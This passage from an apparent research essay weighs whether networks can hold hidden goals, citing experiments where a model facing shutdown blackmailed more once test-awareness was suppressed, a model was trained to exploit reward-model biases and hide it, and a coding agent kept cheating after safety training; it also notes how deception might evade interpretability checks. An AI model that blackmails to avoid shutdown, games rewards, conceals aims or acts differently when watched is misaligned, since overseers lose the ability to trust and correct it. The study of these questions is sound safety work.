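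The other claim is that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. In a relevant experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of attempts in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognizing a test, but the result is not evidence that it was concealing an aim.

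A network can also carry a trace of a hidden objective. The same researchers examined a model that another team had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this from users. At the start of its responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. Neither appeared in a comparison model. Because the other team implanted the objective, the result does not show how often one would arise by accident, but it is evidence against the idea that such networks cannot contain one.

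Arithmetic is a poor proxy for pursuing a goal. One rule can estimate the size of a sum while another finds its last digit, and neither has to stay consistent with anything beyond that one prediction. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards consistency over thousands of steps, since a coding agent that loses track of what it is building will fail. Training might produce a compact representation of the goal or many more rules that together keep the model working toward it, and we can't tell which from studies of addition.

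A model could be dangerous whether it relies on heuristics or algorithms. Even if Leela's look-ahead turns out to be sophisticated pattern matching, Leela would still beat most people at chess. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* accepts that heuristics can approximate any function, so any high-level behaviour could emerge from them. In Belrose and Pope's view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour, so a model whose rules make it behave well in tests and badly elsewhere has whatever goal best describes that pattern. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After safety training, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent, which is a problem whether or not a single aim explains it.

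The circuit studies support one of Belrose and Pope's points, that a system with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it coherently. Their example is a hospital planner that picks whichever plan a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. Given enough plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, instead of devising clever schemes. Leela's late layers sometimes override a winning sacrifice that its middle layers have found, which is a real case of behaviour departing from an internal result.

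The findings are therefore a reason to doubt that a network stores its aim in a separate component, where training could replace it with any other aim. They are very weak evidence about whether a model will behave well only when it believes people are testing it.

These findings matter more for detecting deception. Llama 3 still got most of the affected sums right after one type of arithmetic rule was silenced. If a deceptive tendency consisted of similarly overlapping rules, removing one part could leave most of it intact, and a search for a single responsible component could fail. The Jacobian lens might not help either. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic with enough practice and bypass the shared space that their lens reads.
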